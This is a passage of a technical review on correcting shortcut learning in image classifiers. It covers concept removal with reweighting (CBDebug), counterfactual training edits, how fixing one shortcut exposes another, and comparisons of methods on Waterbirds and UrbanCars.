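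The comparison with removing the cue from the input probably used a worse edit at test time than the edits that made the matching images. Wang and Lu also measured how far each corrected prediction was from the prediction on the image without the cue, where 0 means identical and 1 means no closer than the original prediction. Removing the cue from the input scored 0.36 on Waterbirds, but it would have scored 0 if it had produced the same image. A better edit might narrow the gap between the two methods.

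A mask also makes simpler remedies possible, such as training on the bird alone, which resembles the most successful objective in the clothing experiment. Some cues can't be masked. A colour cast covers the whole image, including the object, and the tone of a text is spread over all its words.

### Removing named concepts and retraining

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input only by its scores for human-readable concepts, so a person can find a shortcut by name and delete it. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to identify the spurious concepts in two such image models, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. PIP-Net represents concepts as typical image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses phrases such as "hooked seabird beak" or "harbor".

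Deleting the concepts isn't always enough, because the remaining concepts may reveal the deleted ones. The researchers therefore used the deleted concepts' scores to reweight the training examples. They trained a small classifier to distinguish real combinations of concept scores and labels from combinations with shuffled labels. Each example gets a weight of η/(1 − η), where η is the estimated probability that its combination comes from the shuffled set. In the 1,000 X-rays, shuffling would produce about 250 abnormal films with a marker instead of 450, so each of those films gets a weight of 250/450, or 0.56. Each of the 50 abnormal films without a marker gets a weight of 5. After weighting, the marker and the diagnosis are unrelated.

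The full method, CBDebug, also edits examples that follow the correlation. For instance, it may blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water without changing the label. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Concepts removed, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
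| Retraining with reweighting only | 74.2% | 55.6% |
| Retraining with edited images only | 75.5% | 25.9% |
| CBDebug (both) | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removing concepts without retraining made Post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the model used so few concepts, roughly 10 to 30, that it had left out relevant ones in favour of the shortcut. After users deleted concepts such as "beach", "lake" and "forest", ordinary retraining led the model to rely on new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo".

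The edited images helped PIP-Net, but reweighting produced all of the improvement in Post-hoc CBM. When a language model, rather than users, chose the concepts to delete, reweighting alone again scored higher on Waterbirds than the full method, 61.9% against 58.3%. Post-hoc CBM's results varied a lot between runs (the table shows a standard deviation of about 15 points for reweighting alone), so the small differences between the two methods mean little. The jump from 13.9% to over 50% is much larger and required no counterfactual images.

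### When one shortcut replaces another

Li and colleagues found that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others, on both UrbanCars and ImageNet. This also happens with methods that don't use counterfactuals, such as Just Train Twice. In Alavi's experiments on UrbanCars, that method eliminated the loss of accuracy from unusual backgrounds, but the loss from unusual objects near the car grew to 16.4 percentage points.

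Alavi shows that accuracy can fall in this way even if reliance on the second shortcut stays the same. Suppose a bird classifier adds up evidence from three cues: 2 from the bird, 3 from the background and 2.5 from a watermark. A cue that points to the wrong class counts as negative, and the prediction is right if the total is positive.

| Misleading cues | Total before | Total without the background |
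|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Watermark | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 |

After the repair, the classifier gets images with a misleading watermark wrong. The watermark's weight is still 2.5, but the background no longer outweighs it. Images in which both cues mislead, the hardest case, come closer to being classified correctly. Under the assumptions of Alavi's linear model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it may lower accuracy in another group. The intervention only needs to cover enough shortcuts for the core feature to outweigh the rest.

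Photographs showed the same pattern. In the version of Waterbirds with watermarks, training on edited backgrounds lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training on edited watermarks lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with edited backgrounds, to 85.8% with edited watermarks, and to 98.2% with both. The losses can be much larger when there are more shortcuts. In a set of cat and dog pictures with eight planted shortcuts, training on edits to four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

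The repair can also increase the classifier's actual reliance on the second shortcut. A strong cue slows the learning of others, as in the earlier example of text and image, so suppressing it leaves the classifier more to gain from learning the next one. Distinguishing this from the loss of a cue that had favored the correct class would require measuring how much editing the second shortcut changes the predictions, both before and after the repair.

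Redundancy makes the remaining shortcuts harder to find. Changing the eight planted shortcuts one at a time rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven were enough to maintain it. A test based on changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five runs, while a test based on changes in the score found all eight.

### How the methods compare

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that researchers seldom compare their correction methods with similar ones, partly because different communities use different terms for the same problem. Delzer and Bender made such a comparison on image classifiers, using little training data with very few exceptions to the correlation. They tested group reweighting, last-layer retraining and three methods based on explanations. One of these three projects the shortcut's direction out of the representation, and another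 penalises sensitivity to that direction, much like reliance shaping. The third, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, generates small edits that change the classifier's prediction and adds the edited images to the training set with their correct labels.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than the two simpler ones. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved classifiers most consistently and was the only one of the five that didn't need group labels. Delzer and Bender tested the other four with both the true labels and labels from an automatic method that groups images by which regions the classifier used. The automatic method had trouble with complex features and with very small groups.

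This is some of the best evidence that counterfactual training data can outperform reweighting, but two features of the study may favour that result. Bender also led the work that introduced Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. To treat all methods alike, the study applied group reweighting to a classifier that had already learned the shortcut, whereas researchers normally use it from the start of training.

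Results from separate papers are even harder to compare. On UrbanCars, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 20.0% in Alavi's experiments and 47.7% in Wang and Lu's, which used different networks and training settings. Evidence Reset reached 77.3%, well above the 68.9% that Wang and Lu measured for group reweighting but below the 80.5% that Alavi measured for the same method.
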